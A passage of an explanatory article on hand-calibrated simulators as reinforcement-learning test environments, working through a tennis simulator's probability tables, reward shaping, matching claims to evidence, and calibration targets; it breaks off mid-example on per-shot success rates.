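# Hand-calibrated simulators as test environments for agents

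## What a hand-calibrated simulator is

A simulator is a program that stands in for a real system, taking an agent's action and returning the next situation and a reward. An agent learning to play a sport, set prices or defend a computer network practises on the program instead of on real players, customers or attackers. Every such program contains numbers, such as how likely an action is to succeed, how much tiredness weakens a player or how strong the opponent is. In a hand-calibrated simulator, the designer sets these numbers by judgement and trial, adjusting them until chosen outputs look right, instead of estimating them from data.

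### The loop between agent and simulator

Most agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard scheme. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will. The reward calculation is part of the environment because it defines the task. The designer of a simulated environment therefore writes the rules that determine both the next state and the reward.

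The next state usually depends on chance. A transition probability is the chance that a particular state follows when the agent takes a particular action in the current state. For any one state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. This kind of problem is formally called a Markov decision process, and its transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The numbers that make up the state must therefore include everything that affects these probabilities, such as a tennis player's tiredness if it affects the next shot.

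A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Researchers compare policies by their return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward would count. A factor of 0.99 can also be read as a 1% chance that the interaction ends at each step, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps. Because transitions are random, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs, so the agent aims for the highest expected return, the average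 over all possible runs.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching sometimes leaves a high battery low and sometimes drains a low one completely. If the battery drains completely, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The chapter leaves the probabilities as letters, so a designer has to choose their values before running the simulation.

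Suppose the designer decides that a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one, that a search on a high battery leaves it high 70% of the time, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Its expected returns V(high) and V(low) satisfy two equations:

- V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 × V(high) + 0.3 × V(low)]
- V(low) = 0.9 × V(high)

The solution gives an expected return of about 15.7 from a high battery and 14.2 from a low one. The designer still has to set the probability that a search on a low battery does not drain it. If it is 0.8, a robot that searches once on a low battery and then goes back to the policy can expect 14.0, so recharging is better. If it is 0.9, the robot can expect 14.4, so searching is better. Searching becomes the better choice at about 0.84. A designer without battery records has no particular reason to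 prefer 0.8 to 0.9, but the choice determines whether an agent that learned well would recharge or search on a low battery.

The robot's world is small enough to solve exactly. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that an exact solution requires a known model of the world and a modest number of states and actions. Usually the model is unknown, and the agent has to learn from experience. A hand-written simulator is unusual because the designer set every probability in it and so knows them all, while the agent can learn about them only through trial and error.

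### Numbers and structure

The battery probability in the robot example is a free parameter, a number in the simulator that no source fixes and the designer may choose. The example also contains structural assumptions, which are choices about what exists in the simulator and how it interacts. The battery has exactly two levels, waiting never drains it, and the office never runs out of cans however long the robot searches. Changing the numbers cannot undo these assumptions. For example, no value of the battery probability will make cans scarce.

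Mistakes in a simulator's numbers and mistakes in its structure need different remedies. A designer who doubts a number can change it, rerun the simulator and see whether the best policy changes, but one who doubts the structure has to write a different program. Calibration adjusts only the numbers, so a simulator can match an outside statistic closely and still leave out what makes one real action better than another.

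### Fitted simulators and learned models

A simulator's numbers can be set by hand or fitted to data. In *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Salvat Niell and colleagues (2024) built one simulator of each kind to test a single algorithm. They were designing the algorithm for a clinical trial in which an app would prompt adolescents to take their medication after a stem-cell transplant and prompt patient and parent to play a game together.

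Their first simulator was a maze game with invented numbers. The agent moved as intended with probability 0.9 in good weather and 0.6 in bad weather. Other versions added a tiredness score, which rose with each choice of the hard maze, and the effect of past choices halved every round. In the version with the strongest effect, the simulator subtracted 0.3 times that score from the chance of moving as intended. Invented numbers are good enough here because the maze was meant to show how the algorithm would perform with delayed effects of different sizes.

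Li and colleagues built the second simulator from an earlier app study of 171 pairs of patients and carers, using the 49 pairs whose records had few enough gaps. For each participant, they fitted equations that predict the next day's heart rate, sleep and step count from today's values and both partners' mood, and they used the equations' prediction errors as the simulator's noise. This is a fitted simulator because its designers chose the form of the equations but estimated the coefficients from the data.

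The earlier study, however, had not included any of the prompts that the new algorithm was supposed to choose between, so its records contained no information about their effects. Li and colleagues added those effects themselves. They set the effect of a daily prompt at one fifth of the coefficient that links one day's step count to the next, halved it for users who had recently received many prompts, and set it to zero for the rest of the week once the burden passed a second threshold. They chose the initial size based on a general finding from behavioural science that prompts usually matter much less than what a person did the day before. They also varied the thresholds to see how this changed the comparison between algorithms. So even in this simulator, the part that determines which action is best came from judgement, as can happen wherever the records predate the agent.

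A learned world model relies more heavily on data. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers methods that learn the dynamics, the rule that maps a state and an action to the next state, and combine the learned model with planning. It lists randomness, uncertainty and incomplete observation among the difficulties of learning the dynamics. Such a model is often part of the agent and helps it make decisions, whereas a simulator is separate from the agent and replaces the world. A hand-calibrated simulator is also easier to inspect, because it has a line for fatigue with a number that anyone can question or change. A large neural network may reproduce the effect of fatigue without having any such line.

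People write simulators by hand partly because suitable data is lacking, and partly for reasons of cost and speed. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk et al., 2019) describes games as places to test new ideas quickly, safely and reproducibly, and its football simulator ran about 140 million steps a day on a single six-core machine. That simulator computes the physics of a full match, which takes far more computation per step than looking up a probability and drawing a random number.

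Designers also value control over difficulty. The opposing team in the football simulator follows written rules, and one setting between 0 and 1 changes how quickly it reacts and decides. Kurach and colleagues suggest 0.05 for an easy opponent, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.95 for a hard one. Designers can also switch off the randomness, so a fixed policy against a fixed opponent produces the same match every time.

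### A tennis simulator with published numbers

*Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) describes a small simulator with all of these features. Mohan, an independent researcher, wrote the program alone, used no external datasets and trained the agent in a little over an hour on an ordinary consumer processor. The simulator is a good running example because the paper prints its probability table and most of its formulas, which many papers of this type leave in the code. Mohan acknowledges that the ball has no flight path, the players stand in one of three zones and the opponent never adapts, and makes no claim about real tennis.

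The simulator plays best-of-three-set matches under full tennis scoring and cuts off any match that reaches 750 steps. The state consists of 18 numbers covering the score, who is serving, both players' fatigue on a scale from 0 to 1, the length of the current rally, each player's position and the depth of the ball. The agent has ten actions, but only three or four are available at any moment, depending on whether it is serving, returning a serve or in a rally. For each action, the table gives the base probabilities that the agent wins the point, that it loses the point and that play continues, before any adjustment for the situation. The last column is for the fatigue rule, explained below.

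| Phase | Action | Win | Lose | Continue | Fatigue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Flat serve, wide | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.022 |
| Serve | Flat serve, down the centre line | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.022 |
| Serve | Kick serve, at the body | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.018 |
| Return | Aggressive return | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.024 |
| Return | Neutral return | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.020 |
| Return | Block return | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.016 |
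| Rally | Aggressive groundstroke | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.028 |
| Rally | Neutral rally shot | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.020 |
| Rally | Approach to the net | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.030 |
| Rally | Defensive lob | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.018 |

A flat serve is hit hard with little spin, a kick serve is slower and safer, a block return puts the ball back in play, and a lob is a high, deep ball. Within each phase, the table makes the shots that win more often also lose more often. Mohan chose the values through repeated testing, and one target was for the server to win 74% of points.

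The simulator then adjusts the win probability to the situation. It multiplies the base value by four modifiers, factors that stand for opponent skill, fatigue, pressure and rally length:

win probability = base win probability × skill × fatigue × pressure × rally length

| Modifier | Formula | Values it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent skill | 1 − 0.5 × (skill − 0.5) | 1.075 at skill 0.35, 1 at 0.50, 0.95 at 0.60 |
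| Fatigue | 1 − 0.3 × (agent's fatigue − opponent's fatigue) | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Pressure | 0.95 if both players have at least three points in the game, otherwise 1 | 0.95 or 1 |
| Rally length | 0.98 after more than 8 shots, 0.95 after more than 15, otherwise 1 | 0.95, 0.98 or 1 |

Suppose the agent hits an aggressive groundstroke at deuce, when the players are level with three or more points each. The rally is ten shots old, the opponent's skill is 0.60, and the agent is more tired by 0.2. The win probability is 0.16 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.133, which is 0.027 below the base value of 0.16. The paper has no formula for where that 0.027 goes. The text describes stronger opponents and longer rallies as raising the agent's error rate, but the printed equations cover only winning, so the missing probability could become lost points, longer rallies or a mixture. None of the printed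 modifiers uses court position or ball depth, although both are part of the state.

The simulator represents the opponent almost entirely by a skill number. This is a stand-in opponent, the general term for anything that replaces a real adversary, customer or user in a simulator. Mohan put the opponent's strength into the probabilities, on a scale from 0.35 to 0.60, instead of training or writing a second player. This made it easy to raise the difficulty in steps during training, from 0.40 to 0.44, 0.47 and then 0.50. Mohan writes in one sentence that the simulator draws opponent actions from distributions that suit the context, but the paper doesn't include those distributions, and its account of fatigue describes a model that leaves out the opponent's shots.

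Fatigue comes from an intensity map, the last column of the first table, which assigns each action a fixed amount of effort whatever the opponent does. After each shot, the simulator adds that amount to the agent's fatigue, plus 0.002 times the current rally length, up to a maximum of 1. After each point, both players recover 0.025. Suppose the agent serves flat and then plays five neutral shots, with the rally count starting at zero and rising by one each time. The six shots add 0.122, the rally term adds 0.030, and recovery after the point subtracts 0.025. A player who starts fresh and plays only points like this one reaches maximum fatigue during the eighth point, early in a match that lasts at least twelve games.

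The opponent tires by the same rule, on the assumption that it makes a comparable effort. The paper does not specify which row of the map applies to the opponent, whose shots are not simulated. If the simulator copies the agent's row, the two fatigue levels stay equal and the fatigue modifier stays at 1. If it uses the flat 0.020 per shot that the paper lists as a base increment, each aggressive groundstroke leaves the agent 0.008 more tired than its opponent, and ten of them lower the win probability by about 2.4%. In either case, the agent cannot wear the opponent down by making it run, because the map does not depend on where the ball goes.

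The last part of the design is the reward. A point takes several shots to settle, so an agent that received a reward only at the end would have little to learn from in between. Mohan therefore used a shaped reward, which adds extra bonuses and penalties to the true objective to make learning easier. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding intermediate goals, since a chess program that earns rewards for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game. In the tennis simulator a lost point earns −1, or −0.8 if the agent lost it with an aggressive shot, and every shot that keeps the rally going earns 0.05. A won point earns 1 plus whichever of these bonuses apply:

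- 0.7 on a game point or break point (a break point is one that would give the receiver the game)
- 0.8 for winning a break point
- 0.3 for holding serve, which means winning a game as the server
- 0.4 for winning a rally of more than six shots
- 0.4 for winning with an aggressive action

If the bonuses add up, as the printed formula implies, a break point won by an aggressive shot at the end of a long rally is worth 3.3. Elsewhere the paper mentions small penalties per step, for fatigue and for unfinished matches, but it doesn't give their sizes, so any calculation with the published reward has to leave them out.

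## Deciding which claim the simulator has to support

A researcher could cite a tennis agent that wins nearly all its simulated matches as evidence about its learning algorithm, about real matches, or about how people should play. These uses need different things from the simulator, so it helps to settle on the claim before choosing any numbers. Five common claims, from the least demanding to the most, are:

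1. One learning algorithm beats another.
2. An agent can master this kind of decision at all.
3. Policy X beats policy Y in the real system.
4. Real performance will be about N.
5. People should act as the agent does.

### What each claim requires

A learning algorithm turns experience into a policy. Comparing two of them doesn't require realistic numbers, but the simulator has to contain the difficulty that they handle differently, such as the delayed effects in Li and colleagues' maze. The ranking also has to hold in other simulators with the same difficulty.

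A ranking of algorithms in one simulator often doesn't hold in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that no single algorithm did consistently better across four simulated bodies that had to move forward. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared two popular versions of one body, a one-legged robot called Hopper, on the same physics engine. One version ends the attempt when the robot falls. The other lets the attempt continue without reward after a fall, and its robot has an extra joint. Two algorithms that plan with a learned model, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat the popular algorithm SAC in the first version. In the second, SAC struggled and the other two earned nothing. Removing the rule about falls from the first version hurt MBPO but left SAC and ALM almost unchanged, so that rule can't explain the whole reversal.

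The tennis paper also compares algorithms. A basic deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action with a neural network, won 1 match in 100, while the final agent won almost all of its matches. The basic version lacked both the final agent's "dueling" network, which estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action, and a target network, a second copy that changes less often and steadies learning. Mohan concludes that the dueling network is necessary for stable learning, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the target network.

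A simulator can support the claim that an agent can master a kind of decision only if it contains what makes that decision hard. A program that plays Go meets this condition because it implements the full rules of the game. Mohan's first prototypes of the tennis simulator lacked some of that difficulty. They had no fatigue and didn't distinguish between serving, returning and rallying, and agents won 99–100% of their matches within a few hundred matches of training. A high score may mean only that the simulator is easy, so a random policy's score should appear next to the agent's. In one early version, a random policy won 65% of its service points, and Mohan rewrote the program.

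To support the claim that policy X beats policy Y in the real system, a simulator only has to rank the two policies correctly, even if both scores are wrong. An error that helps both policies equally doesn't change their order, but one that helps only X can reverse it, as a wrong battery probability could for the can-collecting robot. A designer making this claim has to find out which numbers affect the difference between the two policies and concentrate on those.

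Predicting real performance is harder, because the simulated success rate also has to be close to the real one. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained walking robots to find their way through buildings in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, which share a physics engine. For one robot, policies trained in Habitat with detailed physics reached the goal in 49.8% of attempts in Habitat and 22.3% in iGibson. These figures can't both be right for the same real robot, and only measurements on that robot could show whether either is close.

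Advising people requires the most from a simulator, which must rank the actions correctly in every situation the person will meet, including new ones that arise because the person follows the advice. Simulated opponents must respond as real ones would, the person must be able to carry out the action as reliably as the simulator models it, and the reward must match what the person wants. The tennis opponent never adapts, so the agent can repeat the same shot without the opponent learning to counter it. Mohan accepts that the agent's tactics would fail against people who adapt.

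### Solving a simulator or using it as a proxy

Even the claim that one algorithm beats another can mean two things. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that researchers should say which one they intend. Some researchers want to solve a simulator, meaning that they want the best possible policy for that program. Others use the simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment, where an agent learns in a single real environment that the researcher doesn't control and the rewards it earns along the way count. The two aims call for different rules:

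| | Solving the simulator | Proxy for learning in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the simulator | As many as the computer can run | One |
| Restarting from a chosen situation | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Main score | Return of the best policy found | Return earned during learning |

Vandergrift and colleagues ran several small experiments to show how researchers can misread a result when they mix up these aims. In one, they trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, for 50 million steps in each of 20 runs. Its performance rose and then collapsed. A researcher who wants to solve the simulator can save the best policy from before the collapse and call the run a success, but the same run would be a failure for an agent that has to keep learning in a real water-treatment plant.

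Another experiment used PQN, an algorithm that learns quickly by collecting experience from many copies of a simulator at once. On a simplified video game, PQN learned much more slowly with one copy than with 128. The one-copy version also scored lower until Vandergrift and colleagues made it gather more data before each update. Their chart counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step, so the 128-copy version had 128 times as much data at each point. This is reasonable when only elapsed time matters, but an engineer who chose PQN for its speed would lose that advantage when connecting it to one real system.

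Mixing up the aims can also make a result worse than it needs to be. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO to drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard exercise. For the first 2 million steps, they regularly restarted the agent at random positions fairly close to the goal. This agent learned a better policy than ordinary PPO and kept its lead after the restarts stopped. Some of the benefit came from the researchers' knowledge of where the useful positions were. The blog post *Pervasive Simulator Misuse with Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general reason why restarts help. They let an algorithm observe what a different action would have led to, instead of having to estimate it.

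Vandergrift and colleagues find two more problems in ordinary research practice. Researchers usually try many settings for an algorithm, keep the best and discard the other runs, but in a real system the failed attempts would have had consequences. They argue this point with an imagined example and no experiment. Researchers also tend to pause learning and test the current policy with exploration switched off, so the agent stops trying other actions to learn about them. In tests with two common algorithms, this gave smoother and higher scores than the agents earned while learning, although the gap was fairly small. These experiments show that the mistakes can happen, but they don't measure how often published papers make them.

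By these criteria, the tennis study solves a simulator. Mohan discarded more than twenty failed training runs, raised the opponent's skill on a schedule and switched off exploration for the final tests. These choices are legitimate if the aim is a good policy for that program, but they mean the study can't show how well an agent would learn by playing real matches.

One objection is that readers can tell the aim from the context. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that the context can be ambiguous, as with Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer plans with a model of the game that it learns itself, an odd choice if the only goal were to solve Minecraft, since the game itself is more accurate. But Dreamer also trained on 64 copies of the game at once, which no real environment would allow.

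### Replicas and sandboxes

Vandergrift and colleagues deliberately leave out sim-to-real work, in which an agent trains in a simulator and the policy then runs in the real system. The computer scientist Nan Jiang covers that case in a July 2025 blog post, *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*. Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin", a near replica of the real system used to produce the final policy, from a "vibe simulator", a rough simulator used to test the procedure that will later produce a policy from real data.

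The distinction came out of a misunderstanding. Jiang suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks, and a collaborator objected that modelling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project. The collaborator was thinking of a replica, while Jiang wanted a program that took little effort to build and could check that the data collection, the learning algorithm and the final evaluation worked together. The team could then throw away the learned policy.

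A sandbox has to copy the restrictions of the real project that a replica is built to avoid. Suppose a tennis coach has records of 200 matches and wants to learn a policy from them. To test this plan in the tennis simulator, the coach would generate 200 matches with ordinary players and let the algorithm learn only from those. Letting the agent play 1,500 matches of its own, as Mohan did, would test a different plan. If the algorithm fails even in the sandbox, the coach avoids a season of data collection. If it succeeds, the plan is worth trying, though Jiang stresses that nothing guarantees it will work on the real system.

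### The case for crude simulators

By Jiang's argument, even crude simulators are useful. Getting an algorithm to work on a new problem can take weeks or months of trial and error, and mistakes do far less damage in a program than in a clinic or a power grid. Two robot studies go further and show that a policy developed in a simple simulator can work on a real machine.

The older study, *Reinforcement Learning for Pivoting Task* (Antonova, Cruciani and colleagues, 2017), comes from the early years of deep reinforcement learning on robots. Its goal was for a Baxter robot to turn a tool held between two fingers to a chosen angle by swinging its arm and loosening or tightening its grip. How far the tool turns depends on friction, which is very hard to measure precisely.

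Their simulator consisted of standard equations for a two-part arm moving in one plane, plus a simple friction formula with coefficients estimated for one tool. During training they varied the friction at random by up to 10%. They also added random delays and errors to the arm and fingers, because on the real robot the fingers needed about 80 milliseconds to reach a commanded position. They then ran the policy on the robot without further training:

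| Result on the robot | Tool used to set up the simulator | Unfamiliar tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target angle | 28 | 25 |
| Missed the target | 1 | 3 |
| Dropped the tool | 1 | 2 |
| Total trials | 30 | 30 |

The trials repeated the same six movements, and a difference of three successes could easily be due to chance. In a separate simulator test, the policy still reached the target in 40% of attempts when the friction was 250–500% away from its training value.

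In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) compared training in their own simulator with training in V-REP, a general-purpose robot simulator with a reputation for fairly high fidelity. The V-REP policies failed completely on the real robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it. They attribute the failure to V-REP's oversimplified treatment of how a robot carries out commands. That is plausible, but they give no trial counts for the V-REP policies and did not test their own simulator with only the delays removed.

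Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern five years later. Their simple simulator ignored the robot's legs and moved its body straight to the next position, while the detailed one calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second. When one robot was tested with detailed physics in iGibson, policies trained in the simple version succeeded in 62.1% of attempts, against 24.2% for policies trained in the detailed version. On a real Spot robot, the simple policy completed all five test routes, while policies from the detailed training completed between 20% and 60%. Five routes is a small test, but the ranking matched the one in simulation. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple simulator's speed, which let the agent collect ten times as much experience in less than half the training time, and to the detailed training, which led the agent to rely on errors in the simulated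 physics.

These results are a good argument against adding detail for its own sake, and they also show when it is safe to leave something out. Truong and colleagues could ignore the legs because the manufacturer's own controller moves them on the real robot. Antonova and colleagues modelled friction crudely but included the delay that mattered for control. So a simulator can be far from a replica and still produce a usable policy, which Jiang's division into two roles doesn't allow for. But the tennis simulator leaves out where the ball lands and how an opponent adapts, and a player has to handle both in a real match.

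### How claims grow

Both robot teams tested their policies on physical robots, so the 28 successes out of 30 were measured directly and the simulator did not have to predict them. Many papers include no such test, and the claims in their conclusions tend to be stronger than their experiments support.

Mohan's paper, for example, compares two algorithms and measures one agent inside one simulator. Its conclusion goes further, claiming that reinforcement learning "can master a sport", that the agent's serving and returning are better than typical amateur figures, and that the work contributes to a vision of real-world coaching. The limitations section, however, makes no claim about real tennis.

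Mohan compares the agent's 62–69% of service points won with the 55–60% typical of amateurs. But the amateurs played other amateurs, while the agent played against a table of probabilities with a skill setting between 0.35 and 0.55. Nothing connects a skill of 0.50 to any group of real players, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

Publication habits make such claims harder to check. *Towards Deployable RL* (2023) says that papers almost never report failures and that readers can't judge how stable a method is. An engineer needs to know about both the failures and the stability to decide whether to use a method. Some researchers would reply that fast progress in simulation should come first and others can close the gap to reality later. Vandergrift and colleagues answer that authors would still have to say which parts of a result depend on the simulator, since otherwise nobody knows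 what gap to close.

### Wording that fits the evidence

A reader can check a paper by comparing its main sentence with the evidence behind it. These forms fit the five claims:

| Claim | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm beats another | "A scored higher than B in these simulators, with equal tuning, over K training runs." | Several simulators that share the relevant difficulty |
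| An agent can master the decision | "An agent learned to score S on a task that includes these difficulties. A random policy scored R." | A list of what the simulator includes and leaves out, with scores for simple policies |
| X beats Y in reality | "X should beat Y in the real system, because it stayed ahead across all plausible values of the uncertain numbers and in T real trials." | Tests of every number and assumption that affects the difference, and real trials of both policies |
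| Real performance will be about N | "Real performance should be N, give or take E, because past predictions were off by up to E." | Earlier predictions for similar policies, checked against real results |
| People should act as the agent does | "In conditions C, people who followed the agent's choices did better than people who did not." | A trial with people |

The evidence for the tennis agent supports a claim like "An agent learned to win almost every match in a simulator with full tennis scoring and opponents that never adapt, where a simpler agent won almost none."

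## Choosing the numbers and matching outside statistics

Once the claim is settled, the designer can fill in the numbers. The work has five steps:

1. List every parameter in the simulator.
2. Look for a source for each one.
3. For the rest, choose calibration targets, the outside statistics that the simulator should reproduce.
4. Adjust the remaining numbers until it reproduces them.
5. Compare the simulator with other statistics that played no part in the fitting.

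A close match in step 4 does not prove that the numbers are right. How strongly it supports them depends on what the targets measure and whether they are relevant to the agent's choice.

### Listing the parameters

The tennis simulator contains about 40 numbers, not counting the reward. Twenty are base probabilities, two for each of the ten actions, since the chance that play continues is whatever remains. Ten more are the effort values in the intensity map. The rest set how fatigue grows and fades, how large the modifiers are, and when they apply. Mohan names the server's share of points and the average rally length as calibration targets. Two statistics can't determine 40 numbers, so most of them were chosen by judgement.

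A parameter register is a list, published with the code, of every number in a simulator and where it came from. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) has one for its simulator of fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. Pix transfers settle in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. When a victim reports a fraud, the receiving bank can return only what is left in the account, and by then the criminals have often forwarded the money through a chain of accounts known as mules. In 2025 the official recovery scheme returned about 9% of the value in accepted claims. The simulator tests rules for deciding whether to let a transfer pass, hold it for a human analyst or block it.

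Zeimarani and colleagues followed four rules:

- Every number comes from a named source, reproduces exactly one published statistic, or appears in the register as an assumption.
- Every target carries its dates and the regulations then in force. The designers fit a number only to a target from a period whose regulations the simulator models.
- When the simulator misses a target, the designers first look for a behaviour they left out. Only then do they consider a new parameter, which needs a published statistic of its own.
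- The designers fit parameters together if they affect the same total.

The third rule led them to add three behaviours, including criminals abandoning a mule account after a report. A few entries show how the numbers divide:

| Number | Value | Status | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the first mule forwards the money | Median 3 minutes | Sourced | A case in the central bank's training slides |
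| Time to notify the receiving bank | 1 to 3 minutes | Sourced | The central bank's timing manual |
| Chance that criminals abandon a mule account after a report or block | 0.168 | Fitted | Victims' transfers per mule account per month |
| Time an analyst spends on a case | Median 6 minutes | Assumed | None |
| Mix of four types of fraud | 63%, 21%, 8% and 8% | Assumed | None |

An expert's guess, or a language model's, would also go in the register as an assumption.

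A sourced number can still be wrong for the simulator if it describes a different population or period. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) examines where college players should aim. It takes the chance of winning the point from a model of professional matches at the Australian Open, adjusted for each college player's average serve speed, and states that the model describes professionals. A register entry for such a number should name both the population it came from and the population being simulated.

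The age of the statistics also matters. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) models cricket matches in the Indian Premier League. Teams scored an average of 1.34 runs per ball in the seasons from 2008 to 2023 and 1.60 in the next three. A designer who used the average from the older seasons would have set scoring about 16% too low for current matches, even though the data came from the right league.

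### What the 74% target measures

Mohan's calibration history shows how hard it can be to choose a target. In version 1.0 of the tennis simulator, a random policy won 65% of its service points. Mohan found three causes of bias: the serve probabilities were right only for the agent, the opponent's errors did not depend on the quality of the agent's shots, and fatigue affected the agent three times as much as the opponent. For version 2.2, Mohan completely rewrote the simulator, applied the modifiers to both players, balanced the fatigue and checked the base probabilities against statistics from the ATP, the men's professional tour. Mohan describes the 74% target for the server as matching ATP data.

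A tennis player who misses the first serve hits a second, usually slower one, and loses the point if that misses too. *Analysis of points outcome in ATP Grand Slam Tennis using big data* (2025) reports that servers win 73.2% of points when the first serve lands, 57.2% when the second lands, and 64.8% overall. The 74% target therefore fits first-serve points but is about nine percentage points too high for all service points.

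Other figures are consistent with this. Carlos Alcaraz ranked 21st on the tour that season in first-serve points won, with 72.75% (ATP Tour, 2023). An average server who won 74% of all service points would be ahead of Ivo Karlovic, the career leader in the database *Highest ATP Service Points Won Percentage*, who won 72.6%.

The tennis simulator has only one serve per point, so its designer has to decide what that serve represents. If it represents the whole service point, the target win rate for the server should be about 65%. If it represents a first serve that landed, the target should be about 74%, and the simulator needs a second set of numbers for the other points. O'Shannessy (2024) puts the tour average on second serves at 51%. This should be lower than 57.2% if it also counts points lost by missing both serves. Together with the Grand Slam figures, the 51% average implies that about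 four in ten service points go to a second serve.

The published table doesn't produce 74% in any case. Suppose all modifiers equal 1 and the agent chooses at random among the available shots. In a rally, an average shot wins the point with probability 0.1125 and loses it with probability 0.10, so the agent wins 0.1125 / 0.2125, or 53%, of the points that reach a rally. An average serve wins outright with probability 0.367 and leads to a rally with probability 0.523. The agent's share of service points is then:

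0.367 + 0.523 × 0.53 = 0.64

An agent that repeats one serve and one rally shot can win at most 67%, using flat wide serves and neutral rally shots. This is almost the same as the 65% that prompted the rewrite. The trained agent won 65% against an opponent of skill 0.50. The paper doesn't explain which strategy was supposed to produce 74%.

Whether the simulator meets the other target, an average rally of 6 to 12 shots, also depends on which shots are counted. With random play, the agent hits about four shots per point, which is too few. Counting an opponent's reply to each one gives about eight, which is within the range.

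Mohan did not use the return of serve as a target, so it can be used to check the table. Under random play, the same calculation gives the agent 54% of the points on the opponent's serve, while the returner wins 35% in the Grand Slam data. When two equal players meet, one player's share of points on serve and share on return must add up to 100%, but here they add up to 118%. The table therefore favours the agent even against an opponent whose skill setting of 0.50 is meant to be balanced. A designer could find this out with simple arithmetic before any training.

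The excess extends beyond weak serves. O'Shannessy (2022) reports that the top ten players won 45.9% of points on an opponent's first serve after putting the return in play. The figure for random play in the simulator is between 54% and 61%, depending on how many of the lost returns landed in court. The comparison is rough because the simulator doesn't separate first and second serves.

The share of service points won depends on both the serve and the rally that follows, so a designer can raise it by changing either. A narrower target, such as the ATP Tour's Serve Effectiveness measure, would help set the serve rows of the table. It counts only unreturned serves and points on which the server is attacking with the next shot. The designer can then use other statistics to set the rally rows.

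### Why a good match is weak evidence

Even a target with the right definition may have no bearing on which action is best. Consider a rally with only two shots, a safe one and an attacking one, and two possible tables of probabilities:

| | Table A: win | Table A: lose | Table B: win | Table B: lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe shot | 7% | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Attacking shot | 15% | 17% | 17% | 15% |

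Suppose the designer has records of a player who uses each shot half the time. In Table A, this player's average shot wins the point with probability (7 + 15) / 2 = 11% and loses it with probability (5 + 17) / 2 = 11%. Table B gives the same averages. In both tables the player wins 50% of points, and 22% of shots end the point, so the average rally lasts about 4.5 shots. The full distribution of rally lengths is also the same, so a designer who tuned to it could not tell the tables apart.

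An agent would learn opposite lessons from them:

| Way of playing | Points won in Table A | Points won in Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Half safe, half attacking | 50% | 50% |
| Always safe | 58% | 42% |
| Always attacking | 47% | 53% |

The tables have four free parameters and the designer has two targets, so many other tables match the targets just as well. One of them gives the safe shot 6% wins and 6% losses, and the attacking shot 16% of each. With that table, every way of playing wins half the points.

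A statistic for one type of shot distinguishes Table A from Table B. Among points that end on a safe shot, the player wins 58% in Table A and 42% in Table B. Records of a player with different habits would also distinguish the tables. Someone who attacks on 80% of shots would win 48% of points in Table A and 52% in Table B. This gap is too small to distinguish from chance in a single match, so the designer would need at least several hundred points.

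This second option shows a general weakness of calibration targets. They are measured from people's existing behavior, while an agent searches for a different way to behave. A target that reflects only the current mix of actions does not show what would happen if the mix changed, which is what the agent needs to learn.

### Why success rates per shot can mislead

Players tend to attack when the ball is easy to attack, so attacks succeed more often in the records than they would if players attacked every ball. Copying each shot's recorded success rate into the simulator would therefore overstate how well attacking works.

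Suppose half of all balls are easy and half are hard, at random, whatever happened before. The player attacks three out of four easy balls and one out of four hard ones, which still makes half of all shots attacks. The chances of winning and losing the point are:

| | Safe: win | Safe: lose | Attack: win | Attack: lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ball | 11% | 1% | 19% | 13% |
| Hard ball | 3% | 9% | 11% | 21% |
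| Average over all balls | 7% | 5% | 15% | 17% |
| Rates in the player's records | 5% | 7% | 17% | 15% |

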